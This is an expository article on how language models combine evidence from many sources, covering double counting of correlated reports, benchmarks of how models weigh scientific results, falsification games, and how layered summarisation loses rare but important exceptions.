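None of these experiments had an exactly correct answer for how much a further report should add, though they seem to support telling a model to "count each source once". *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) presents a test with an exact answer. Each case has a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources, and each source provides three reports. A report is right 65% of the time. The correlation between reports from the same source varies from 0 (they err independently) to 1 (they are always right or wrong together). The prompt gives the model all these numbers, so a short program could calculate the exact probability that the answer is "yes".

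The program could also calculate a counting rule's error without using a language model. This error is the average squared difference between the probability the rule gives and the exact probability.

| Correlation within a source | Three agreeing reports are worth | Error if every report counts fully | Error if only each source's first report counts | Error if each source gets one vote, by majority of its reports |
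|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for the effective number gives 1.88 and 1.36 for three reports in the two middle rows. It is exact for normally distributed errors with equal variances and correlations, but approximate for yes-or-no reports.

Using only the first report from each source works perfectly if the others are effectively copies, but at a correlation of 0.3 it does worse than counting every report. Suppose there are six reports from two sources, the answer in all six is "yes", and the starting odds are even. If the reports' errors are independent, the probability of "yes" is 98%. Using one report from each source gives 78%, which would be correct only if the other four reports added no information.

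Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such cases to four models, with and without an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. Without the instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but three of their 5,952 answers. With it, both models followed the rule and became less accurate. When the errors in a source's reports were independent, the instruction raised each model's error by 0.044, equivalent to a typical miss of about 21 percentage points.

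The same instruction had different effects on cheaper models. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to give agreeing reports too much weight. The instruction raised its error by 0.030 when the reports erred independently and lowered it by 0.030 when they were fully dependent. GPT-6 Luna, which ran without a reasoning step, often returned the starting probability unchanged. The instruction lowered its error by 0.014 in the independent cases, even though Luna seldom followed it correctly.

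Two older open-weight models overcounted more severely. Three fully dependent reports should count as one, but Qwen2.5 32B counted them as 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B as 5.5. The instruction considerably reduced these errors. A developer who tested the instruction only on older models, or only on literal copies, could therefore conclude that it was safe and then make a stronger model less accurate by using it.

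The strong models did better with a more careful note, which said that a copy or rewording adds nothing, that different original reports from one source may each add something, and that the amount depends on how the source produced them. With this note, error rose by at most 0.0002 for any of the four newer models at any level of correlation. When the reports were fully dependent, the note helped Haiku much less than the stricter instruction did, so the best wording depends on the model as well as the evidence.

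These cases are easier than a real review because the prompt gives the correlation. When Shao and colleagues instead described the dependence only in words, Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. Both had done so in all 998 cases when given the correlation. Some imprecision is unavoidable without the correlation, and reviewers almost never have it.

Reviewers can at least specify what they want to count once. If they count each trial once, two papers about the same patients would not be treated as two confirmations. Counting each research team once would also discard a team's second trial in different patients, even though the two trials' errors may be largely unrelated.

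## Whether language models weigh results by strength

After identifying which sources are independent, a system must still weight each result by how much it should affect the conclusion. Reviewers running a meta-analysis use a formula for this, whereas a language model writing a summary combines results by an implicit rule, which researchers usually infer by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes.

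*Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) was an early study of whether models' summaries reflect their inputs taken together. The researchers had a range of models, including GPT-4, summarise film reviews and clinical trials. For films, a program rated how positive each summary sounded, and the researchers compared that rating with the film's Rotten Tomatoes score. GPT-4's summaries tracked the score more closely than those written by the site's own staff, with a correlation of 0.90 against 0.84. But even the best models' summaries changed too much when the researchers reordered the same inputs, and too little when they changed the mix of positive and negative ones.

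The Rotten Tomatoes score is the share of critics who liked a film. That is a reasonable way to describe how critics received it, but a model could match the score perfectly by counting favorable reviews.

For the clinical trials, the researchers had a better target because they compared each summary with a meta-analysis, which gives precise trials more weight. But the program they used to classify summaries as reporting a significant effect or not was right about only 68.6% of those written by human reviewers. About a third of the reviews found a significant effect, so answering "not significant" every time would have done nearly as well. In one case, the reviewers wrote that low-quality evidence from two small trials favoured ibuprofen for children's migraines. The program recorded no significant difference, although the meta-analysis had found one.

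DeYoung and colleagues also proposed a remedy, in which the software generates several different summaries and keeps the one closest to a separately calculated aggregate, or keeps none if they all disagree with it. This can correct a badly balanced summary, but if the aggregate is a tally of studies, the method will select the summary that best matches the tally.

### When no single study gives the right answer

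In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) gave models the studies that experts had reviewed and asked them to draw a conclusion. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome under one treatment compares with that under another, and the model must answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". One question, which comes with three studies, compares a catheter-implanted device with medical therapy for preventing strokes. The review's answer is "no difference".

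DeepSeek V3 did best of the 24 models tested, with 62.4% of its answers correct, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 was right 92.45% of the time when every source supported the review's answer and 41.21% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that the models lack the scepticism experts apply to weak studies. The pattern remained when they prompted the models to summarise each study's design and participants and to grade its evidence.

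A model that only counted its sources' answers would do well when they all agreed with the review and badly when they didn't. It would do worse than DeepSeek V3, which scored 41% on questions where no source gave the right answer on its own. Counting can't produce an answer that no source gives, so this score suggests that DeepSeek V3 sometimes did more than count.

The gap between 92% and 41% may also have causes other than tallying. Several small trials can each have too little power to detect an effect that shows up when a reviewer pools them. To answer a question about such trials, a model has to estimate the pooled effect, and for 215 of the 329 articles it had only an abstract to work from. It could therefore answer wrongly because it miscalculated the pooled effect, even if it did not tally the studies.

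The models did worst when the review's answer was "uncertain effect", and they tended to choose a definite answer instead. Reviewers often judge an effect uncertain after considering the whole body of evidence, so a study read alone will seldom lead to that answer. Many of these questions are probably among those where no source agrees with the review, and a model that avoids expressing doubt would get them wrong however it combines studies.

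Polzak and colleagues also used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether a source agreed with the review. They gave it the source alone and checked whether its answer matched the review's. If it misread a study presented alone, it probably misread the same study alongside others. Where a question has only one source, the check and the benchmark question are almost the same task, so their results should nearly always match. This would widen the gap even for a model that weighed evidence perfectly.

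All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how current models perform. A more lasting limitation is that the design scores only the final answer, so it can't distinguish between two models that reach the same wrong answer by weighting the same studies quite differently.

### Measuring the weight a model gives each result

If a model states a probability before and after each result, the change shows how much weight it gave that result. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) used this idea to build a benchmark called EDB-Bio, described in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* It has about 96,000 cases from three fields of biology: the effects of drugs on gene activity in cancer cells, the genes that cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits.

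Each case starts with a hypothesis that a real experiment tested directly. The researchers withheld that experiment from the model and gave it up to 16 other results, some related to the hypothesis, such as the effect of the same drug on other cells, and some unrelated. To measure the model's updates, they asked for its probability that the hypothesis was true with no results, then with one, then with two, and so on. If a new result raises that probability from 40% to 60%, the odds go from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 2.25, so the model has given the result a weight of 3.5 decibans.

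In one case, the hypothesis is that the drug encorafenib increases the activity of a particular gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. In one related result, the gene's activity fell by about 28% in lung cancer cells, and in another it rose by about 45% in skin cancer cells. Both changes are statistically significant. Counting these two results would give a tie, but a biologist might ask which cells are more like stomach cancer cells. In the hidden experiment, the drug did increase the gene's activity.

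Igoe and colleagues then compared the weights with what the hidden experiments found. If a model moves its odds by 10 decibans in favour of a group of hypotheses, the odds that those hypotheses are supported should be ten times as high as after an update near zero. The slope measures how much the real odds change for each deciban of update, among cases where the model started from a similar probability. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size on average, a slope below 1 means they are too large, and a slope above 1 means they are too small.

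Every model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a slope below 1, which means it overreacted to the evidence. The slope was lowest, at 0.13, for Qwen3, an open model with 30 billion parameters, when it answered without reasoning first. When it updated by 10 decibans, the evidence justified only 1.3. Starting from even odds, it would move to a probability of 91% when it should have moved to 57%.

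Part of this overreaction comes from the measurement. Models that write out a probability may give slightly different numbers when asked the same question twice, and Igoe and colleagues took only one answer at each step. Some apparent updates are therefore random variation, which pulls the slope towards zero. They acknowledge this, but random variation can't account for all of the overreaction, because a version of Qwen3 that always gives the same answer to the same input still had a slope of 0.41.

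### Overreaction and counting

On average, the models in EDB-Bio raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after opposing ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones. They also gave different weights to different kinds of evidence, whereas a model that only counted would give every supporting result the same weight and every opposing result that weight with a minus sign. For the genes that cancer cells need, the sizes of the models' updates largely followed a ranking of relevance that biologists had drawn up, with tests of the same gene in similar cells at the top.

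The models weighed some other evidence less sensibly. In the drug cases, Claude Opus 5 gave too much weight, relative to more specific measurements, to summaries of a drug's effect across the whole genome, which reveal little about any one gene. In the genetic cases, all the models gave too much weight to a variant's links with other traits. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that flaws in the experts' ranking may partly explain this.

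Tallying can look like overreaction. A tally ignores the extra strength of strong results, but it also exaggerates weak ones, and where most results are weak, this is enough to produce a low slope. Suppose nine in ten supporting results are worth 1 deciban and the tenth is worth 20, and a model gives each of them 5. Starting from even odds, a weak result justifies a probability of 55.7% and a strong one 99%, so on average the hypotheses are true about 60% of the time. That corresponds to 1.8 decibans, so the slope is 1.8/5, or about 0.35. The model would appear to overreact even though it gives the most important result only a quarter of its proper weight. In the drug cases, 88% of the results were inconclusive, so a low slope there does not rule out some tallying.

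Another experiment tested whether models combine conflicting results consistently. The researchers took the clearest supporting result in a case and made a copy with an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. They showed a model each result alone and then both together. If a model adds up weights of evidence, its response to the pair should equal the sum of its responses to each result alone.

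GPT-5.6 Sol missed that sum by 0.26 decibans and Claude Opus 5 by 1.55, while Qwen3 without reasoning missed it by 7.54. The two leading models therefore come close to the additive rule Turing used. A model could add badly chosen weights perfectly, so the test measures consistency rather than accuracy. It also cannot distinguish weighing from counting, because two opposed results of equal strength cancel under either rule. A test that set one strong result against several weak ones would be more informative.

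The order of the results made little difference to the leading models. Igoe and colleagues placed the same strong supporting result at four positions in a list of ten. Putting it first had no detectable effect on GPT-5.6 Sol and lowered Claude Opus 5's final belief by 0.27 decibans. These models were much less sensitive to order than those DeYoung and colleagues studied in 2023, although ten short, structured records are much easier to handle than a stack of papers.

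### Good rankings and poor probabilities

The benchmark also scores the final probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the hidden experiment supports the hypothesis and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Half of the hypotheses are supported, and a forecaster who ignores the evidence and always answers 50% scores 0.25.

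The table gives each model's Brier score and the chance that it rates a randomly chosen supported hypothesis above a randomly chosen unsupported one. Ibis0 is Igoe and colleagues' name for the versions of Qwen3 they trained on the task.

| Model | Brier score | Chance of ranking a pair correctly | Error in combining opposed results (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 0.334 | 66% | 7.54 |
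| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0.297 | 70% | 2.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 74% | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 75% | 1.55 |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | 0.207 | 73% | 0.98 |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | 0.193 | 77% | 0.94 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 82% | 4.16 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked about three pairs in four correctly, but both scored slightly worse than a constant answer of 50%, mainly because the probabilities they gave were too low. A likely reason is that the benchmark differs from ordinary biology. Only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the gene measurements in the original data are positive, so a model familiar with the field would start from a low probability. On the genetic data, which come from a catalogue of mostly positive findings, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.202, much better than the constant answer.

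The scores therefore reflect the models' starting odds more than their use of evidence. A simple correction to the probabilities, fitted on cases with known answers, improved Claude Opus 5's score to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.206. Telling the models to start from 50% helped less and made their rankings worse. However, starting odds can't explain the overreaction, because the slope is based only on comparisons between updates that began from similar probabilities.

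Training produced a larger improvement. Two of the Ibis0 versions received a reward based on the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its actual belief. If a hypothesis has a probability q of being supported and the model states p, the expected score is

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = (p − q)² + q × (1 − q)

The model can change only the first term on the right, which is smallest when p equals q, so exaggerating or hedging worsens its score. The third version, the classifier, outputs a number instead of text and was trained with a different proper scoring rule.

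All three versions beat the constant answer in every field. The version that answers in text without reasoning had a slope of 0.89, which may differ from 1 only by chance. The classifier had the best Brier score but a slope of 0.41 and a large error in combining opposed results. A model can therefore give accurate final probabilities without giving each result the right weight, which matters if a later stage of a synthesis uses those weights.

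Training helped only partly in a new field. When the researchers trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third, its probabilities were much better calibrated than the untrained model's, but it was no better at telling supported hypotheses from unsupported ones. It had learned how confident to be in general, and perhaps only that half of the hypotheses are supported, but not what counts as strong evidence in the new field. A developer who wants a model to weigh clinical trials would probably need to train it on cases from clinical trials.

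### Looking for the result that would refute a guess

A model can weigh only the results it sees, and research agents choose what to look for. Igoe and colleagues also tested this choice by having models pick which of 16 hidden results to reveal next. When asked directly, the trained model chose no better than the others. When software used the trained model's probabilities to calculate which result would reduce its uncertainty most, the first choice yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best leading model's choice. A model can therefore assign reasonable probabilities but fail to use them when deciding what to check.

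People are known to make this kind of mistake. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told volunteers that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed something like "even numbers rising by two" and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. The real rule was "any three increasing numbers", so the answer was "yes" each time. A "yes" to these sets was certain under either rule, so it had a likelihood ratio of 1 and a weight of zero decibans. Repeating such tests, even a hundred times, would not help decide between the two rules, but one "yes" to 1, 2, 7 would refute the narrower rule.

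In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models play a version of this game. Each game starts with three numbers that fit four rules, including the hidden one. On each of 45 turns, the model states its current guess at the rule, proposes three new numbers, and is told whether they fit the hidden rule. The researchers tested eight models, three of them both with and without a reasoning step, making eleven set-ups.

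Success rates ranged from 6% of games for the smallest Qwen3 model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every set-up, the models proposed more sets that fitted their current guess than sets that broke it. The ratio of sets that broke the guess to sets that fitted it ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, and set-ups with higher ratios tended to succeed more often.

That correlation is only part of the explanation. Switching on reasoning raised the success rate of the largest Qwen3 model from 33% to 41%, even though its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The model found rules more often while testing its guesses less critically, so reasoning must have helped in some other way.

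Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. Under the first, the model takes a property of its last set and proposes a set with the opposite property. Under the second, it looks for two complementary rules, with each set belonging to one or the other, so a set that gets a "no" is an example of the second rule. With reasoning on, the two instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Without reasoning, the first raised it from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%. The researchers also trained models to behave as if they had received the instructions, and the training carried over to a different discovery task and to correcting mathematical mistakes.

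*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. The model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden rule is "animals". It has 20 turns to find the rule by proposing three items at a time. Its first guess is usually too narrow, and only items outside that guess can show that it is wrong. A second copy of the same model judged whether the items fitted the rule, and its occasional errors had no clear effect on the results.

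The twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat won the most, at 75%, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B won 68%. GPT-5-Nano won only 12%, although it is also a reasoning model. Only 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were meant to confirm its current guess, compared with 66% to 82% for models without a reasoning step. Across the twelve models, the correlation between win rate and the share of confirming tests was −0.78.

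Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their games so that tests outside the guess would usually be the useful ones. But if a guess is too broad, only a test inside it can refute it. They therefore had a model compare each guess with the hidden rule and counted how often a test refuted a wrong guess. The rate ranged from 18% of tests for Llama 4 Maverick to 59% for GPT-OSS-20B.

A model also has to replace the refuted guess with a better one. GPT-OSS-120B refuted its own guesses slightly more often than GPT-5.2-Chat, yet won fewer games. In failed games, models often moved to guesses that only partly overlapped with the hidden rule, or switched to spelling rules such as "all items start with the letter a". GPT-5.2-Chat made at least one guess of this kind in 92% of the games it lost. Because a refutation doesn't identify the correct replacement, even a model that looks hard for exceptions may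 respond to one by adopting a worse theory.

These results apply only loosely to literature reviews, where an agent searches for cases instead of inventing them. Still, an agent that believes a drug is safe for the liver and searches for "liver safety" may find different papers from one that searches for "liver failure" and the drug's name. The models in both studies are also at least a generation behind current ones.

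### Reproducing an expert's conclusion

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tests searching and weighing together. Its benchmark, SciConBench, turns more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews into questions, and agents must search the web and write a conclusion of about a paragraph. The main test used 268 reviews published after the training data of the original eight systems ended. In what the researchers call a clean room, software removes the review and anything published after it from the search results, so that agents can't look up the experts' answer.

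A language model then splits both conclusions into single facts and compares them. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, with a penalty for facts that contradict it. Recall is the share of the facts in the experts' conclusion that the agent covered. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the original eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best F1 score in the clean room, 0.337. It scored 0.508 without the clean room, so much of its apparent skill at synthesis came from finding the review. Among newer models, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 in the clean room. When Jung and colleagues submitted the experts' own conclusions as answers, they scored 0.95, so imperfect scoring explains only a small part of the shortfall.

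A low score can have many causes besides poor weighing. An agent may never find a crucial trial, or the clean room may remove a legitimate source along with the forbidden ones. An agent also loses points if it leaves out a fact the experts mention or adds a correct one that they don't. Judging the facts is also difficult. Two doctors who checked a sample agreed on only 69% of their precision labels, and the scoring model agreed with them at about the same rate.

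The agents' logs show more clearly what went wrong. Jung and colleagues read 20 of them and found synthesis errors in 18 and errors in finding or choosing sources in 6. In some, the agent presented evidence as firm when the reviewers considered it very uncertain, which is a clear failure to weigh it. In others, the agent gave effect sizes that appeared in none of its sources, and no change to the merging rule would prevent that.

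Products that could read the reviews made similar errors. OpenEvidence, a search tool for clinicians, ran outside the clean room and scored 0.522, but about half of its answers contained at least one fact that contradicted the review. Experts had already weighed the trials and published the result, so for those questions, reading the review accurately would have helped more than weighing the trials better.

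## What repeated merging does to an exception

A language model that gives one result too little weight may still mention it in a summary. In a layered system, the next model receives only that mention, and the model after that receives only a summary of it. Repeating a merge can therefore have a very different effect from doing it once. For simple merging rules, a reader can calculate the effect of repetition exactly.

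### Majority votes in layers

The calculation comes from the study of elections. Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, reviews a model in which people form groups at random and each group elects a representative by majority vote. The representatives then form groups and vote in the same way, and this repeats until one person remains. In *Stability of leadership in bottom-up hierarchical organizations* (2005), he writes that the model may apply wherever majority verdicts are combined from the bottom up. In a synthesis, the documents correspond to the voters and the summaries to their representatives.

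Suppose a share p of the documents reports an exception, and software merges them in threes, keeping whichever verdict has the majority. A group reports the exception if all three members do (probability p³) or if exactly two do (probability 3p²(1 − p)). The share after one layer is therefore

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

A minority share of 10% falls to 2.8% after one layer, 0.23% after two and 0.0016% after three. The proportion of the share that survives each layer drops from 28% in the first to 0.7% in the third, because p′ is close to 3p² when p is small.

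Repeated merging eventually eliminates any share below one half and pushes any share above one half towards 100%, which helps when most sources are right. If nine independent sources are each right 60% of the time, two layers of three-way votes give the right verdict 71.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a single vote of all nine. A designer who tests a layered system on questions like these will see only a small loss.

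Groups with an even number of members can tie. Galam assumes that a tie leaves the standing view in place, so a challenger needs three votes in a group of four:

p′ = p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p)

The challenger's share now grows only if it starts above (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%. Below that, it shrinks at every layer, even if it starts as a large majority.

| Starting share and group size | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
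|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, groups of three | 2.8% | 0.23% | 0.0016% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 45%, groups of three | 43% | 39% | 34% | 26% | 17% | 8% |
| 70%, groups of four, ties to the standing view | 65% | 57% | 42% | 20% | 3% | below 0.01% |

A summariser would behave like the last row if it repeated the accepted view whenever there was an even split. The bias is weaker in larger groups, and Galam puts the threshold for groups of six at 65%. In *The drastic outcomes from voting alliances in three-party bottom-up democratic voting* (2013), he settles ties by chance. If each side wins half of them, the threshold returns to 50%.

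### When the grouping picks the winner

Voting in layers can also produce a result that contradicts the overall count. Suppose four of nine documents support A and five support B, and the software groups them as AAB, AAB and BBB. A wins two of the three groups and therefore the final vote, although B has more documents. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002) call this the compound majority paradox in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election* and note that it has occurred in American, British and French elections.

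Four A's can be placed among nine positions in 126 ways, and A wins in 27 of them, or 21%, so this result doesn't require an unlucky arrangement. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*, put the probability of the paradox at 12.5% for three large groups of equal size, assuming that every level of support within a group is equally likely.

Galam's formula would give A a 38% chance in the nine-document case instead of 21%, because it treats each document as a separate random draw, so A sometimes gets five or more. Lanchier and Taylor (2013), in *Galam's bottom-up hierarchical system and public debate model revisited*, fix the number of supporters in advance, which they consider more realistic for small populations. They find that this makes the change from near-certain defeat to near-certain victory sharper.

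With a fixed number of documents, a reader can also work out the smallest minority that can win. In the nine-document case, A needs two votes in each of two groups, so the minimum is four documents. With 27 documents and three layers of threes, it is 2³ = 8. With 1,000 documents in groups of ten, where six votes make a majority, it is 6³ = 216, so a view with 216 documents can beat the other 784 if its documents fall into the right groups. Software that sorts documents by topic before merging them could produce those groups by accident.

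Layering also makes the verdict more sensitive to misreadings. *Designing Stable Elections* (2020) compares a single majority vote with a two-tier vote in 51 groups of equal size. If each vote has a small chance of being corrupted, the errors are about 5.7 times as likely to change the outcome of the two-tier vote as that of the single vote.

### One exception among 1,000 documents

Suppose the claim is that a drug never causes liver failure, and the alternative is that it does so in one patient in 20,000. A trial of 100 patients with no liver failure is certain if the claim is true and has a probability of about 0.995 if the alternative is true. Its likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.005, or 0.022 decibans. A collection holds 999 such trials and one report of a liver failure that has passed thorough independent checks. That report has a ratio of 1/10,000, or −40 decibans. A single calculation,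 starting from even odds, gives

1.005^999 × 1/10,000 = 145.8 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.015

The claim has a probability of about 1.4%. Suppose software merges the documents in groups of ten, so that 1,000 documents become 100 summaries, then ten summaries, then one report. The table shows what happens to the exception under four merging rules.

| Merging rule | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
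| Keep the majority verdict | All 100 summaries support the claim | All 10 support it | Supports the claim, with no exception |
| Rank findings by frequency | Exception comes last in one summary | Exception comes last in one summary | Exception comes last or is missing |
| Report any exception | One summary reports it | One summary reports it | Reports it, along with every false alarm |
| Add the weights | 99 summaries at 0.22 decibans, one at −39.8 | Nine at 2.2 decibans, one at −37.9 | −18.4 decibans, or odds of about 0.015 |

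The majority rule loses the exception at the first layer, where nine agreeing trials outvote it. Anyone who then checks the final report against the 100 summaries will find that the summaries all agree. Galam describes the same effect in a simulated organisation of 16,384 people who vote in groups of four. Although 68.62% of the members oppose the president, support is 100% at the two levels directly below the presidency.

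Ranking findings by frequency keeps the exception as long as there is room for it. The exception competes for space with the other findings from ten documents in the first layer, and with every finding in the collection by the last. If the final report has room for twenty findings and more than twenty appear in at least two documents, the exception, which appears in only one, is cut.

The rule "report any exception" always keeps the liver failure, but it also keeps every mistake. Merging can also add false exceptions to those already in the documents. If each of the 111 merges has a 1% chance of adding a false exception, the chance that at least one does is 67%.

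Some systems instead score each source by how well it agrees with the others. This would hurt the exception most, since it agrees with none of them. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tested a majority-based score on sets that each had two truthful, four uninformative and one adversarial source. The uninformative sources scored between 0.95 and 0.98, while both truthful sources had negative scores. Summaries that relied on these scores led to correct answers on only 56 of 299 questions.

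Adding weights gives the right answer only if the weights are right. If nobody has confirmed the liver failure, its ratio might be 1/38, the same as for a study with a 5% chance of a serious flaw. The odds in favour of the claim would then be 145.8/38, or 3.8 to 1, which is a probability of 79%. A majority verdict would happen to be on the right side, but the reader would not know that the probability had fallen from 99%.

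### Why addition does not depend on grouping

Weights can be added in layers without changing the total, but taking an average of averages can change the result. *Monoidify! Monoids as a Design Principle for Efficient MapReduce Algorithms* (Lin, 2013) gives the example of the numbers 1 to 5, whose average is 3. If a program averages 1 and 2, then averages 3, 4 and 5, and finally averages the two results, it gets (1.5 + 4)/2 = 2.75. To get the correct average, the program can keep each group's sum and count, which are (3, 2) and (12, 3). These add up to (15, 5), and dividing 15 by 5 gives 3.

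*Data Cube*, a paper on databases, classifies operations by how much information each group has to pass on. For a sum, count, maximum or minimum, one number per group is enough, and an average needs two. For the median or the most frequent value, no fixed amount is always enough. A finding that comes second in every group can be the most frequent overall, so a program needs the count of every finding from every group to identify it.

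Computer scientists call a summary mergeable if combining summaries loses no accuracy compared with summarising all the raw data at once (*Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries*, 2018). Unlike a majority verdict, a total weight of evidence is mergeable in this sense.

Rounding can distort the result, though. If every summary rounds its weight to a whole number of decibans, the 99 groups without an exception go from 0.22 to 0, and the final total becomes −40 instead of −18.4. The total still includes the exception but loses the evidence from the other 999 documents. The same evidence is lost when a model describes each of the 99 groups as "almost no evidence either way".

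Duplicates can again make the answer depend on how the papers are grouped. Suppose a second paper describes the same patient with liver failure. If both papers are in one group, the software can identify the patient and count the case once, at −40 decibans. If they are in different groups, it will count the case twice, for a total of −80, unless the summaries include enough detail to show that the patient is the same.

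### Why later layers cannot restore a lost weight

Suppose a model summarizes ten documents by writing only that most of them support the claim. The dissenting document might be the confirmed liver failure, or it might be a small trial with an ambiguous result, worth −0.022 decibans. The summary is the same in both cases, so the next model can't treat them differently. But the correct probability of the claim, given all 1,000 documents, is 1.4% if the document is the liver failure and 99.3% if it is the small trial. Even a more capable model at the top could only estimate how often a summary like this one omits something important.

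Information theory expresses this as the data processing inequality. The mutual information I(A; X) measures how much learning X reduces uncertainty about A, on average. In *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026), X is an original text, Z is a compressed version of it and A is the answer to a later question:

I(A; Z) ≤ I(A; X)

The two sides can be equal. For example, a total weight reduces 1,000 documents to one number without losing any information about the claim, if the likelihood ratios are correct. But that number is useless for a different question, such as whether the drug harms only people who already have liver disease. The paper stresses that the writer of a summary does not know which questions will come later. These often concern details that are easy to leave out, such as a negation, a unit or a rejected option.

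*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) gives a minimum error rate for answering a question from a compressed memory that holds too little information. Identifying which of 1,000 equally likely documents contains the exception takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. A yes-or-no verdict supplies at most one bit, so the paper's formula gives an error rate of at least (10 − 1 − 1)/10 = 80%. The actual minimum is higher, because a yes-or-no verdict can lead to at most two different guesses, which means a guess would be wrong at least 99.8% of the time. The system can still recover the exception by going back to the documents, if it kept them.

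One-bit verdicts can nevertheless work well when the sources are alike. *Error Probability Bounds for Balanced Binary Relay Trees* (Zhang, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2011) studies networks in which sensors send yes-or-no reports and each relay merges two reports into one. Such a network can't outperform a centre that receives all the raw measurements. But if the sensors are independent, equally accurate and better than chance, its error rate approaches zero as the number of sensors grows.

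The rule their relays use depends on which error is more common. A relay passes on an alarm if either input contains one when missed events are more common, and only if both do when false alarms are. Suppose each sensor raises a false alarm 20% of the time and misses 30% of real events. With sixteen sensors and four layers, both error rates fall to about 6%. Counting all sixteen reports at once, with the best threshold, would give 0.7% false alarms and 2.6% missed events.

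*Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (Tay, Tsitsiklis and Win, 2008) shows that with a limited number of layers, one-bit messages can come close to the best possible rate of improvement as sensors are added. This result assumes many independent sources of equal strength. A collection with one confirmed liver failure among 999 weak trials is far from meeting that assumption.

### The chance of surviving every layer

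A summary in prose does not have to give a single verdict. It can state that nine trials found no liver failure and that one report describes a case. If each layer keeps the exception with probability r, independently of the others, the probability that it survives L layers is

r × r × … × r = r^L

| Chance of surviving one layer | 3 layers | 5 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
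| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

For an exception to have a 95% chance of surviving three layers, r must be at least 98.3%. Over ten layers, r must be at least 99.5%.

How many merges an item goes through depends on how the software arranges them. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) compares merging in sequence with merging in a tree. Merging 1,000 documents in sequence can rewrite the earliest one 999 times. A tree that merges them in pairs needs ten layers, and one that merges them in tens needs three. If r, the chance that an exception survives one merge, is 99%, an exception in the earliest document has a 0.004% chance of surviving the sequence, a 90% chance in the tree of pairs and a 97% chance in the tree of tens.

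Later documents in a sequence go through fewer rewrites, so an exception in a random position would survive about 10% of the time. The comparison also makes the trees look better than they should, because merging ten summaries probably discards more than adding one document to a running summary, so r should be lower in the tree of tens. *ConCise* (2026) similarly argues that when research takes several rounds, facts from early rounds are gradually lost if each round rewrites the summary, but not if the system only adds new notes to the old ones.

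In practice, r is unlikely to be constant. *Facts as First-Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026) reports a test in which 91% of a project's rules survived one round of summarising, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. If r had stayed at 91%, 75% of the rules would have survived three rounds. One reason for a faster fall is that an exception has more competitors in higher layers.

Differences between exceptions have the opposite effect. Suppose half are so striking that every layer keeps them, and the other half survive each layer 80% of the time. The average r in the first layer is 90%, which would imply 35% survival after ten layers, but 55% would actually survive because all the striking ones remain. A developer should therefore measure survival over the full number of layers rather than extrapolate from one, and should measure exceptions separately from ordinary facts. *Facts Without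 Rules* (2026) does something similar for messages between AI agents, with one survival score for facts such as times and decisions and another for statements that limit where those facts apply.

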